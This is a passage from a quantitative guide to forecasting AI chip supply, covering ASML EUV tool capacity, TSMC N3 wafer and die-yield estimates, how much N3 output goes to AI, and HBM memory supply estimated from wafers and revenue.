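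Even small upgrades matter because the installed base is much larger than a year's deliveries. A 5% speed increase across 275 tools adds as much capacity as 14 new tools, or about a fifth of ASML's low-NA shipments in 2026. ASML recently raised the 3800E's rating from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, almost 5%, so gains of this size are realistic for a single model. It is less clear how many older tools will receive similar upgrades.

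A model works best with a separate row for each tool version, listing the number of tools and their effective rate. An upgrade then changes the rate, and a delivery changes the number of tools. This prevents a common form of double counting, in which a modeller enters a tool at its upgraded speed from delivery and then adds the upgrade again later. Retirements can stay at zero for now, because EUV entered mass production only around 2020 and Patel expects fabs to still be using tools from that time in 2030.

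### From delivery to production

A tool starts exposing product wafers some time after it ships. ASML builds and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and sends it to the customer on several aircraft. Engineers then reassemble and retest it in the fab, which Patel says takes "many, many months". This timeline assumes that the customer has a finished cleanroom.

Suppose the process takes six months and ASML delivers its 65 tools evenly through 2026. Tools that arrive after June contribute nothing that year, and those that arrive earlier run for only part of it. The 65 tools together provide about 8 tool-years in 2026, where one tool-year is one tool running for a full year. They provide about 57 in 2027 and the full 65 each year from 2028. In practice, ASML's sales are higher late in the year, which delays the capacity further.

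Finished chips take longer still, because a wafer can need up to six months to pass through a fab, followed by packaging and testing. A tool that ASML ships in January 2028 might therefore expose its first product wafers that July and contribute to finished AI chips early in 2029. A forecast of AI chips in 2030 depends mostly on tools shipped by the end of 2028, so ASML's current plans for 2027 and 2028 matter more than any tools it might build later.

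### Patel's calculation, step by step

Patel bases his estimate of three and a half EUV tools per gigawatt on the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips: 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, of which about 20 use EUV, so the N3 wafers alone need about 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel says that the N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, but he does not say how many passes a wafer of either type needs.

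The missing numbers can be estimated. N5 is an older process than N3 and should need fewer EUV passes. If each N5 wafer needs 15, the N5 wafers would use 90,000 passes. That leaves 810,000 for DRAM, or about 4.8 per wafer.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | Passes per wafer | Total passes | Tool-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 | 1.9 |
| N5 logic | 6,000 | 15 (assumed) | 90,000 | 0.2 |
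| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 (implied) | 810,000 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 2,000,000 | 3.4 |

The last column divides each number of passes by the 591,300 that one tool makes in a year. The exact total is 3.38 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 and uses for his ceiling of 200 gigawatts in 2030.

Assuming 10 or 20 passes per N5 wafer still implies between 4.6 and 4.9 passes per DRAM wafer. Patel's rounding has a larger effect, because a true total of 1.9 or 2.1 million would change the DRAM figure to about 4.2 or 5.4. The calculation therefore supports only a rough estimate of about five passes per DRAM wafer.

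Five passes per wafer is also an average across memory makers, and Micron's 1β DRAM uses no EUV. If a fifth of the DRAM wafers came from such a process, the rest would need about six passes each to bring the average to 4.8.

The same 3.4 tools can make a gigawatt's worth of chips every year, so adding 3.4 tools raises annual output by one gigawatt. About two of them have to be in TSMC's fabs and 1.4 in the memory makers' fabs, and extra tools at TSMC can't make up for missing ones at SK Hynix.

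ASML does not say how its EUV shipments divide between logic and memory. In the second quarter of 2026, logic accounted for 51% of its system revenue and memory for 49%, but those figures include DUV tools and tools used to make non-AI chips. A modeller has to assume a split and test how much the result depends on it.

### How sensitive the result is

The estimate changes a great deal with tool speed, and noticeably with the number of passes. The table shows the tool-years needed per gigawatt in four cases, all at 90% availability. The middle column uses the rough speed estimate above for a 3800E, and the last uses its rated speed, which no fab is likely to achieve.

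| Case | Total passes | 75 wafers an hour | 107 wafers an hour | 230 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 2.00 million | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| No EUV in DRAM | 1.19 million | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 25 passes per N3 wafer | 2.28 million | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 passes per DRAM wafer | 2.55 million | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

If new tools expose about 107 wafers an hour, making a gigawatt of chips a year takes 2.4 of them instead of 3.4. The 85 low-NA tools that ASML plans for 2027 could then support 35 gigawatts of chips a year instead of 25, if all of them were used for AI. No plausible change to the number of tools shipped that year would matter as much, so the effective rate is the better use of a modeller's limited time.

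Of the pass counts, DRAM's affects the total most, because each gigawatt needs three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers. One more pass on every DRAM wafer adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt, or 8.5%, compared with 55,000, or just under 3%, for one more pass on every N3 wafer.

EUV use is now rising in DRAM. Dassen told investors that the newest generations, known as 1b and 1c, use more EUV layers. Memory makers have been replacing groups of DUV exposures with single EUV exposures. In logic, ASML expects another increase at A14, the 1.4 nm generation that follows 2 nm, and a larger one at A10, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Some layers will need two or more low-NA exposures, so a modeller should count exposures instead of layers. High-NA tools could reverse part of the increase, since chipmakers report replacing three EUV masks with one.

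Faster tools reduce the number of tools needed per gigawatt, while higher pass counts increase it. If DRAM went from five passes to eight while the average tool went from 75 wafers an hour to 107, a gigawatt would need 3.0 tools, not far below Patel's 3.4. His ratio could therefore remain roughly right for some years, even though he holds both inputs fixed.

An average for the whole installed base can still be misleading in a model of one node. Fouquet expects new tools to go mainly to 2 nm production and later to 1.4 nm, while many of the upgrades will go to tools on older nodes. Rubin uses N3, so some of the extra EUV capacity for it will have to come from upgrading tools TSMC already has.

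It helps to convert tool counts into wafer counts separately for each process. At Patel's rates, one EUV tool can support about 2,500 N3 wafers per month, or about 10,000 DRAM wafers per month at five passes each. A line that makes 100,000 N3 wafers per month would need about 41 tools if each exposed 75 wafers an hour, or about 28 at 107 wafers an hour.

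## Estimating logic wafers and working dies

Every quarter, TSMC reports each node's share of its wafer revenue, but it does not publish how many wafers it makes on each node. Dividing a node's revenue by an estimated price per wafer gives the number of wafers. The size and yield of the dies determine how many chips those wafers can supply.

### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI estimates N3 output this way for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. The calculation for the fourth quarter of 2025 has three steps:

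1. N3 wafers brought in $8.01 billion.
2. At about $20,000 a wafer, TSMC shipped about 400,000 of them, or 133,000 a month.
3. If TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at this level, the world total was about 445,000.

N3 revenue should be calculated from TSMC's wafer revenue, not its total revenue. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives total revenue of $33.7 billion for the quarter and N3's share of wafer revenue as 28%. Wafer revenue excludes other income such as advanced packaging, which brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that wafers accounted for about 85% of the quarter's total revenue, so taking 28% of the total gives $9.4 billion and about 470,000 wafers, which is 18% too many.

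Epoch AI estimates the price per wafer at $17,000 to $22,000, so the same revenue implies between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. TSMC's share of world capacity adds less uncertainty. At a price of $20,000, Epoch AI's range of 85% to 95% for that share puts the world total between about 421,000 and 471,000 wafers.

For most AI chips the TSMC figure is more useful than the world total, because Nvidia cannot use another company's 3 nm wafers without redesigning its dies. The world total matters more if designers begin to split their orders among foundries. According to Chiam and colleagues, Tesla already has chip programmes at both Samsung and TSMC.

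TSMC's total output provides a loose check on Epoch AI's estimates of N3 wafer volume. TSMC's *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026) report that the company shipped 15.0 million wafers of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI's four quarterly estimates for N3 add up to about 1.28 million wafers, or 8.5% of that total, while N3 earned 24% of the year's wafer revenue. An N3 wafer would therefore cost almost three times as much as TSMC's average wafer, which is plausible for what was then its newest node in wide use. This check would detect an error of a factor of two, but not one of 10%.

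### The bias from a fixed price

Epoch AI compares its results with SemiAnalysis's estimates of N3 shipments. Dividing N3 revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer count gives the average wafer price at which the two methods would agree.

| 2025 | N3 revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Price that would reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
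| Q2 | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Q3 | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Q4 | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |
| Year | $25.55 billion | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | $21,600 |

Epoch AI's count is higher in every quarter and 8% higher for the year, probably partly because it assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer throughout. Customers pay different prices depending on the version of N3 they use, how much they order and when they signed their contracts. If the true average was nearer $21,600, assuming $20,000 would overstate the number of wafers TSMC made. The price that would reconcile the two counts also varies between quarters without a clear trend, so some of the gap may come from errors in SemiAnalysis's counts.

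An error of 8% in one year is tolerable, but assuming a fixed price causes larger errors over a long series. If the actual price rose 5% a year while the model held it constant, the wafer count would be 28% too high after five years, and the modeller would mistake price increases for growth in wafer output.

TSMC's average price per wafer has risen much faster than that, but the average is a poor guide to the price on any one node. An analyst on TSMC's January call estimated that the average had risen around 20% in each of the past two years. TSMC's revenue per wafer shipped rose about 17% in 2025, which roughly supports the estimate. Much of the increase comes from customers moving to newer, more expensive nodes. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that price increases in recent years had only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. A modeller who raised the N3 price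 by 20% a year would probably undercount wafers badly.

The problem is already visible in 2026. TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter, and N3's share of wafer revenue rose to 33%, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. If wafers still made up 85% of revenue, N3 brought in about $13.1 billion. At $20,000 per wafer, that would be 655,000 wafers, 64% more than three quarters earlier, although TSMC had opened none of its new N3 fabs. At $25,000, it would be 524,000, or 31% more. Some of the growth is surely real, because TSMC has been getting more wafers from its existing fabs, but a modeller should check an increase this large against what the fabs could physically make.

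### How many dies fit on a wafer

A round wafer wastes space at the edge, where rectangular dies do not fit. A standard approximation allows for this:

**Dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)**

Here *S* is the area of one die and *d* is the usable diameter of the wafer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that 3 mm is lost at the edge, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm.

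A die at the 26 by 33 mm limit has an area of 858 mm². The wafer's usable area of 67,887 mm² would fit 79 such dies if no area were wasted. The edge correction removes 22, leaving about 57.

The formula underestimates the count for dies this large. A 294 mm circle holds 64 whole dies of 26 by 33 mm, laid out in a grid with four dies meeting at the wafer's centre, which is 12% more than the formula gives. The formula is more accurate for small dies, because each partial die wastes little area. A modeller can use it for phone chips, but should count rectangles for the biggest AI dies.

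### How many of them work

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects land at random, so that a die works only if none lands on it:

**Yield = e^(−A × D)**

*A* is the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. TSMC does not publish *D* for N3, so the table uses several values for a die of 8.58 cm². The last column is for a chip with two such dies, assuming that 90% of these chips survive packaging.

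| Defects per cm² | Die yield | Working dies per wafer (of 64) | Finished two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84% | 54 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 42 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 50% | 32 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 42% | 27 | 12 |

Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with larger dies at the lower end. For the largest possible die, a 50% yield corresponds to about 0.08 defects per cm² and an 85% yield to about 0.02.

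The same defect density lowers yield much less for small dies. At 0.05 defects per cm², a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, would have a yield of 95%, and one wafer would supply about 580 working chips. Reducing defects therefore helps AI chips more. Cutting defects from 0.10 to 0.05 per cm² raises the output of the largest dies by more than half, but that of the small ones by only about 5%.

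The formula tends to underestimate the yield of large dies for two reasons. First, defects often cluster, so several may land on one die and leave its neighbours undamaged. Murphy's model, a common alternative that lets the defect density vary across the wafer, gives 45% instead of 42% at 0.10 defects per cm², and 66% instead of 65% at 0.05. Second, designers add spare computing units to large chips so that they can switch off a faulty unit and still sell the die. This can raise the usable yield by much more than the choice of formula does. A published yield for a product may already include these repaired dies, so adding an allowance for them could count them twice.

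### From chips back to wafers

Epoch AI runs the calculation in the other direction, to find how many wafers a known number of chips used:

**Logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

"Dies per wafer" must account for the number of dies in each chip. A wafer with room for 64 of the largest dies has room for 32 pairs, so a million two-die chips need 1,000,000 ÷ (32 × 0.65 × 0.90), or about 53,000 wafers. Using 64 instead of 32 would wrongly halve the estimate.

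The equation also has to be solved separately for each node. AMD's upcoming MI400, for example, combines N2 compute dies with other dies made on N3, so each chip needs wafers from both nodes. Adding the two wafer counts together would hide a shortage at either node.

### Why more EUV tools do not always mean more wafers

At 75 wafers an hour and about 20 EUV passes per N3 wafer, the 65 low-NA tools that ASML expects to ship in 2026 could support about 160,000 N3 wafers a month, more than TSMC's entire N3 output at the end of 2025. Even if ASML had sent TSMC every tool, TSMC could not have used them all for N3 because it had no room to install them.

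Chip tools need a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled conditions. An N3 line also needs machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, which all take up floor space. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the limit on N3. In March 2026, they expected that TSMC would be unable to add enough capacity to meet demand for the following two years.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, similarly said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC was then planning to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026, and Wei expected this to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with the larger increase coming in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has since raised the budget to between $60 and $64 billion, but the extra spending will take just as long to increase wafer output.

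Spending is also a poor measure of future capacity because newer nodes cost more to equip. TSMC says that adding capacity for a thousand wafers per month costs substantially more at N2 than at N3, and will cost still more at A14, the node after N2. A forecast that assumes wafer output grows in line with spending would therefore be too high.

Until the new fabs open, TSMC has to get more output from its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC is moving some process steps to other fabs. TSMC is also raising productivity and converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to share capacity among N7, N5 and N3.

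When TSMC converts N5 tools to N3, a model should subtract the lost wafers from N5 as well as add the new ones to N3. The B300 uses N5-family wafers, so each conversion can increase Rubin supply at the expense of Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026. Revenue data do not show how large this transfer has been. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 28% in the third quarter of 2026, but total revenue grew so much that N5's revenue in dollars probably rose.

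The limit may shift from buildings to tools as new cleanrooms open. In July, Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it worked with its toolmakers well in advance. In October, he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, and ASML said that month that it could not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. A model can account for this by calculating how many wafers the cleanrooms could hold and how many the tools could expose each year, then using the lower number.

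### When the new N3 fabs open

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size. Wei said so when announcing an exception for N3, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend*. That plan had three new N3 fabs, and on 15 October 2026 TSMC added a fourth. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) gives these dates:

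| Fab | Expected start of mass production | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Under construction |
| Arizona, United States (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 | Installing equipment |
| Tainan, Taiwan (newly announced) | First half of 2028 | Planned |
| Kumamoto, Japan (second fab) | 2028 | Planned for N3 |

In the spring, Focus Taiwan reported a date of the second half of 2027 for the Arizona fab. The date is now more precise, and TSMC says the fab is slightly ahead of schedule. The schedule for the newest Tainan fab looks very fast for a project announced in October 2026, since Wei estimates that a new building takes two to three years. A cautious forecast would allow for the Tainan fab slipping into the second half of 2028 or later.

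TSMC has not disclosed the capacity of the newest fab, so a modeller has to guess how many wafers it will add. Output also rises gradually after a fab opens. Suppose a fab opens in July 2027 and increases production evenly over twelve months until it starts 30,000 wafers per month. It would start only about 45,000 wafers in 2027 and 315,000 in 2028, compared with 360,000 in a full year at capacity. Because production and packaging take time, most of the AI chips from the fab's first months would appear in 2028.

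This supports the expectation that supply will be tight in 2027. Only the first Tainan fab and the Arizona fab are due to open that year, and neither can run at full capacity for most of it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that N3 was still in short supply in September 2026.

### How much N3 goes to AI

Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 output to jump from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. The increase is so sharp because the main AI chip designers are moving to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia is switching from Blackwell to Rubin, Google has moved its TPUs to N3, and Amazon started its first Trainium3 wafers in early 2026. Meanwhile, many phone processors are moving to N2, whose annual capacity TSMC expects to more than double in 2027.

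The shift in share could increase AI's supply of N3 wafers by roughly 43% without any new fabs. SemiAnalysis's count for the fourth quarter of 2025 is equivalent to 1.54 million N3 wafers a year. If output stayed at that rate, AI would get about 0.92 million wafers a year at a 60% share and 1.32 million at 86%. Getting all the remaining wafers would then add only 16% more, so growth after 2027 would have to come mostly from new N3 capacity or from N2.

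These shares include ordinary processors and networking chips, so a modeller cannot treat 86% of N3 wafers as GPU and TPU wafers. Epoch AI's figures are much lower, at about 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, but they cover only accelerators from four designers, as a share of combined N3 and N5 output.

The 2027 share is a forecast from a paid model that outsiders cannot inspect, and Chiam and colleagues made it before TSMC announced its latest fab. TSMC's revenue mix is at least moving in the expected direction. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 21%. But the category also includes PC processors, and the figures cover all of TSMC's nodes, so they cannot confirm the share for N3.

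### Testing the claim about phone wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers planned to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They calculate how many AI chips TSMC could make if it moved 5% or 25% of those wafers to AI. Dividing their chip counts by the number of wafers moved gives the output per wafer they must have assumed.

| Share moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
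|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 4.6 | 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 6.4 | 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two results for Rubin are consistent, allowing for rounding. The "0.1 million" figure could be as high as 0.15 million, which corresponds to 6.9 GPUs per wafer, so the larger case is the better guide.

Even so, 6.4 GPUs per wafer looks low. If Rubin has two dies close to the maximum size, as the B300 does, the yields above give 14 to 24 finished GPUs per wafer, and 109,250 wafers would make about 1.6 to 2.7 million GPUs. Yield alone would explain the 6.4 figure only if 22% of dies worked, which is far below Epoch AI's range.

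The other N3 chips in a Rubin system probably explain much of the gap. Chiam and colleagues list the Vera processor, the NVLink 6 switch that connects the GPUs, other network switches, and signal processors for optical links. If their estimate includes wafers for all of these, then at 19 GPUs per wafer, the GPU's own dies would use only about a third of the wafer area allotted to each GPU. The supporting chips would need twice as much area as the GPU, which seems high, so Chiam and colleagues may also have assumed a low yield for a new product.

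Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt fits this explanation. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, those wafers would yield about 350,000 Rubins, leaving 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the data centre. At 19 per wafer, they would yield more than a million, leaving less than a kilowatt for each, which is less than a B300 draws by itself. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, though, so the match is not independent confirmation.

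The claim of 0.7 million GPUs is therefore reasonable if the freed wafers have to supply complete systems, and probably too low if they only have to supply GPU dies. A model can use about 6.4 GPUs per wafer for totals that include processors and networking, such as the 60% and 86% shares, and 14 to 24 for wafers set aside for GPUs alone. Applying the GPU-only ratio to AI's whole share of N3 would overstate the number of Rubin GPUs by a factor of two to four.

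It is less clear that phone makers will give up so many wafers. Chiam and colleagues point out that phone makers placed their orders expecting sales to grow slightly, while rising memory prices made a fall of more than 10% look likely. Wei was less worried in January, because TSMC mostly supplies expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices. TSMC's smartphone revenue then fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose 10% in the third. That rise doesn't show that phone makers kept all their N3 wafers, because N2 production was growing quickly and they could have bought more N2 wafers while giving up some N3. Until TSMC or its customers report a transfer, the 5% case is a safer starting assumption than the 25% case.

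## Estimating high-bandwidth memory supply

Every extra accelerator that TSMC makes from wafers freed up from phone chips also needs HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do not regularly publish how many HBM stacks they ship, but a modeller can estimate the number from the wafers they process or from their revenue. Using both methods is useful because they are prone to different errors.

### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

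HBM starts as DRAM wafers. The fab makes the memory cells and also etches thousands of narrow vertical holes into each die, which it fills with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power between the layers of the stack. The memory maker tests the dies, grinds the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre to expose the copper on the back, and cuts it into individual dies. It then stacks working dies on a base die and bonds the connections. The stack must pass further tests, at full speed and at high temperature, before it goes to TSMC for packaging.

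Testing before stacking catches most of the bad dies. But each bonding step can crack a die or leave a connection open, and one bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. If every layer has the same chance of success and failures are independent, the losses compound:

**Stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)**

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
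| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

At a 98% yield per layer, a memory maker uses about 15 dies for every working 12-layer stack and 22 for every working 16-layer stack. The 16-layer stack holds a third more memory but uses 45% more dies. Real 16-layer stacks probably do worse, because both types have to fit within the same height of about three-quarters of a millimetre, so the 16-layer stack needs thinner dies, which warp more easily.

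Nvidia's Rubin uses HBM4, and most public yield figures for HBM4 come from unnamed industry sources. Samsung had reportedly raised its HBM4 yield close to 80% by August (Wang, 2026, *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%*). In November, a Korean report put SK Hynix's yield above 70% (杨, 2026, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*). If these figures cover only the stacking of 12 layers, they correspond to yields of 98.2% and 97.1% per layer, so a difference of about one percentage point per layer would explain the whole gap.

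The two figures may cover different steps, so they do not show that Samsung is ahead. One company might count only stacking losses while the other also counts DRAM dies that failed earlier. SK Hynix has not confirmed its figure, but it told investors in October that its HBM4 yield was above plan and that it had raised its target.

Yield also depends on what the customer will accept. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Nvidia wanted each HBM4 data pin to run at about 11 gigabits per second, which memory makers struggled to achieve at acceptable yields. Another buyer may accept the slightly slower stacks that Nvidia rejects. Media reports later suggested that Nvidia had relaxed its requirement, which would increase usable supply without any new equipment.

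### The trade ratio

HBM uses much more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM does. The trade ratio measures this:

**Trade ratio = bits per ordinary DRAM wafer ÷ bits per HBM wafer**

Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at about three, rising to nearly four with HBM4 in 2026 and higher still with the next generation, HBM4E, in 2027. Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, similarly says that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit and that the ratio increases with each generation (S&P Global, 2026).

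The vias and the much wider data connection take up space that could have held memory cells, and stacking losses waste some of the remaining bits. HBM4 doubles the connection's width to 2,048 bits, which helps explain why the trade ratio is rising. Published trade ratios normally compare working output, so they already include yield. A modeller who divides by the ratio and then subtracts stacking losses counts those losses twice.

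Because of this ratio, HBM uses a far larger share of the world's DRAM wafers than of its DRAM bits. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of roughly 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, or about 9% of all DRAM bits. If HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, meeting that demand takes 22–28% of the wafers.

### Counting wafers

The physical method follows the production line from wafers to stacks:

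**Stacks = HBM wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stack yield ÷ layers per stack**

Micron is a good example because there is an estimate of how many HBM wafers it processes. Industry sources cited in *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) put the figure at 40,000 to 50,000 a month in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that an HBM stack covers 11 by 11 mm. If the DRAM dies are the same size, about 500 fit on a wafer. The two yields below are assumptions.

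| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| HBM wafers per month | 45,000 |
| Working dies per wafer (80% of 500) | 400 |
| Working 12-layer stacks per wafer (80% stack yield) | 26.7 |
| Stacks per month | 1.2 million |
| Gigabytes per wafer, at 36 GB per stack | 960 |
| Gigabytes per month | 43 million |

Micron's revenue provides a rough check. Its HBM sales exceeded $1 billion in the quarter to February 2025, grew by nearly half in the next quarter and reached almost $2 billion in the one after, for a total of about $4.5 billion over nine months. At 43 million gigabytes a month, the average price would have been $11.60 per gigabyte, just below the $12 to $15 that Epoch AI uses for HBM2e, an older generation.

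The check rules out only large errors. If both yields were 70% instead of 80%, each wafer would supply 735 gigabytes and the implied price would be about $15, which is just as believable. Better yield data would tighten the estimate more than a better wafer count would.

권 also reports that Micron plans to add up to 60,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. That would raise its capacity from about 45,000 to 105,000 wafers a month, an increase of 133%. But if the trade ratio rises from three to four and an ordinary DRAM wafer holds as many bits as before, each HBM wafer would supply only 720 gigabytes, and Micron's output in gigabytes would grow by 75%. Newer DRAM processes fit more bits on a wafer, which would make up some of the difference.

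The same figures can test Patel's estimate of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips. His logic figures imply about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, which would carry 101 million gigabytes of HBM. At 720 to 960 gigabytes per wafer, this takes 105,000 to 140,000 wafers. The processors that accompany the GPUs also need ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues give 1,536 gigabytes for each Vera processor, and Nvidia pairs one Vera with two Rubins, which adds 269 million gigabytes. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds three times the 960 gigabytes assumed for an HBM wafer, this takes about 93,000 more wafers. The total is 17–37% above Patel's figure, a reasonable match given how many of the inputs are guesses. The calculation also implies that the ordinary DRAM in AI servers competes with HBM for wafers.

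### Working back from revenue

The financial method needs only two numbers:

**Global HBM market = one company's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market**

For Micron, Epoch AI uses the revenue figures above. For SK Hynix, it starts from DRAM revenue and the company's statements about the share that came from HBM, which was roughly 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. If Micron earned $2 billion in a quarter and had 21% of the market, the whole market would be worth $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025.

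| HBM market, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum | Annual figure from Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 | about 18 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 | about 35 |

The sums match Micron's totals closely, but Epoch AI used those totals to check its quarterly figures, so the match is not independent evidence. Goldman Sachs' estimate of $36 billion for 2025 is more useful support. The dip in early 2025 appears to be real, since HBM shipments reportedly fell that quarter after Chinese buyers stockpiled memory in late 2024.

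An error in market share changes the estimate more for a small supplier than for a large one. If Micron's share were 18% instead of 21%, the market in the example would be $11.1 billion, or 17% larger. The same three-point error for a supplier with 60% of the market would change the result by about 5%.

Shares are also changing quickly. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites projections that SK Hynix's share of HBM bits will fall from about 59% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, while Samsung's rises from 20% to 28%. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung earned more from HBM than SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. If Bernstein is right, SK Hynix's share of revenue was below half that quarter, and a modeller who divided its revenue by 59% to estimate the whole market would underestimate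 the market by at least 15%.

### When higher prices look like higher output

The financial method gives the size of the HBM market in dollars, so a modeller has to divide by the price per gigabyte to estimate how much memory is available for AI chips. If the market doubles from $35 billion to $70 billion while the average price rises from $12 to $18 per gigabyte, supply grows by only a third, from 2.9 to 3.9 billion gigabytes. A modeller who kept the price at $12 would think that supply had doubled and would predict far too many chips.

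This is already happening elsewhere in the memory business. SK Hynix's total third-quarter revenue more than quadrupled from 2025 to 2026, and its factories could not have increased volume nearly that much. Micron's PC and phone memory business shipped less memory in its latest quarter while higher prices drove its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

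HBM prices move differently because suppliers usually agree them with customers a year ahead. Micron had settled price and volume for all its 2026 HBM by December 2025. HBM revenue in 2026 is therefore a fairly good guide to volume, once the modeller allows for the higher price of HBM4. Revenue in the first quarter of 2027 will be harder to interpret because new, much higher contract prices take effect then.

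Long-range revenue forecasts also imply different supply volumes depending on the assumed price. In December 2025, Micron expected the HBM market to reach about $100 billion in 2028. That would buy 8.3 billion gigabytes at $12 per gigabyte, but only 4.2 billion at $24, slightly less than the demand that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for 2026.

An outdated price also distorts estimates of how tight supply is. Epoch AI values the HBM that chips use at an assumed price. If contract prices rose by half and the assumed price stayed the same, chips that actually used 90% of the world's HBM would appear to use only 60%. Converting the market into gigabytes, separately for each generation of HBM, avoids this error.

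### More memory in every chip

Nvidia's demand for HBM has grown faster than its chip sales because each new chip carries more.

| Chip | HBM | Stacks × layers | DRAM dies | HBM relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 5 × 8 | 40 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 6 × 8 | 48 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 × 8 | 64 | 2.4 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 × 12 | 96 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 8 × 12 | 96 | 3.6 |

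Demand for high-bandwidth memory can rise even when the number of chips stays the same, if sales shift towards chips with more memory. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of H100 and H200 shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. Average memory per chip across the two models therefore rose 59%, from 83 to 132 gigabytes, in under a year.

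The B300 continued the trend in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the HBM Nvidia used almost tripled that year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market roughly doubled. Memory's share of the four big US designers' spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

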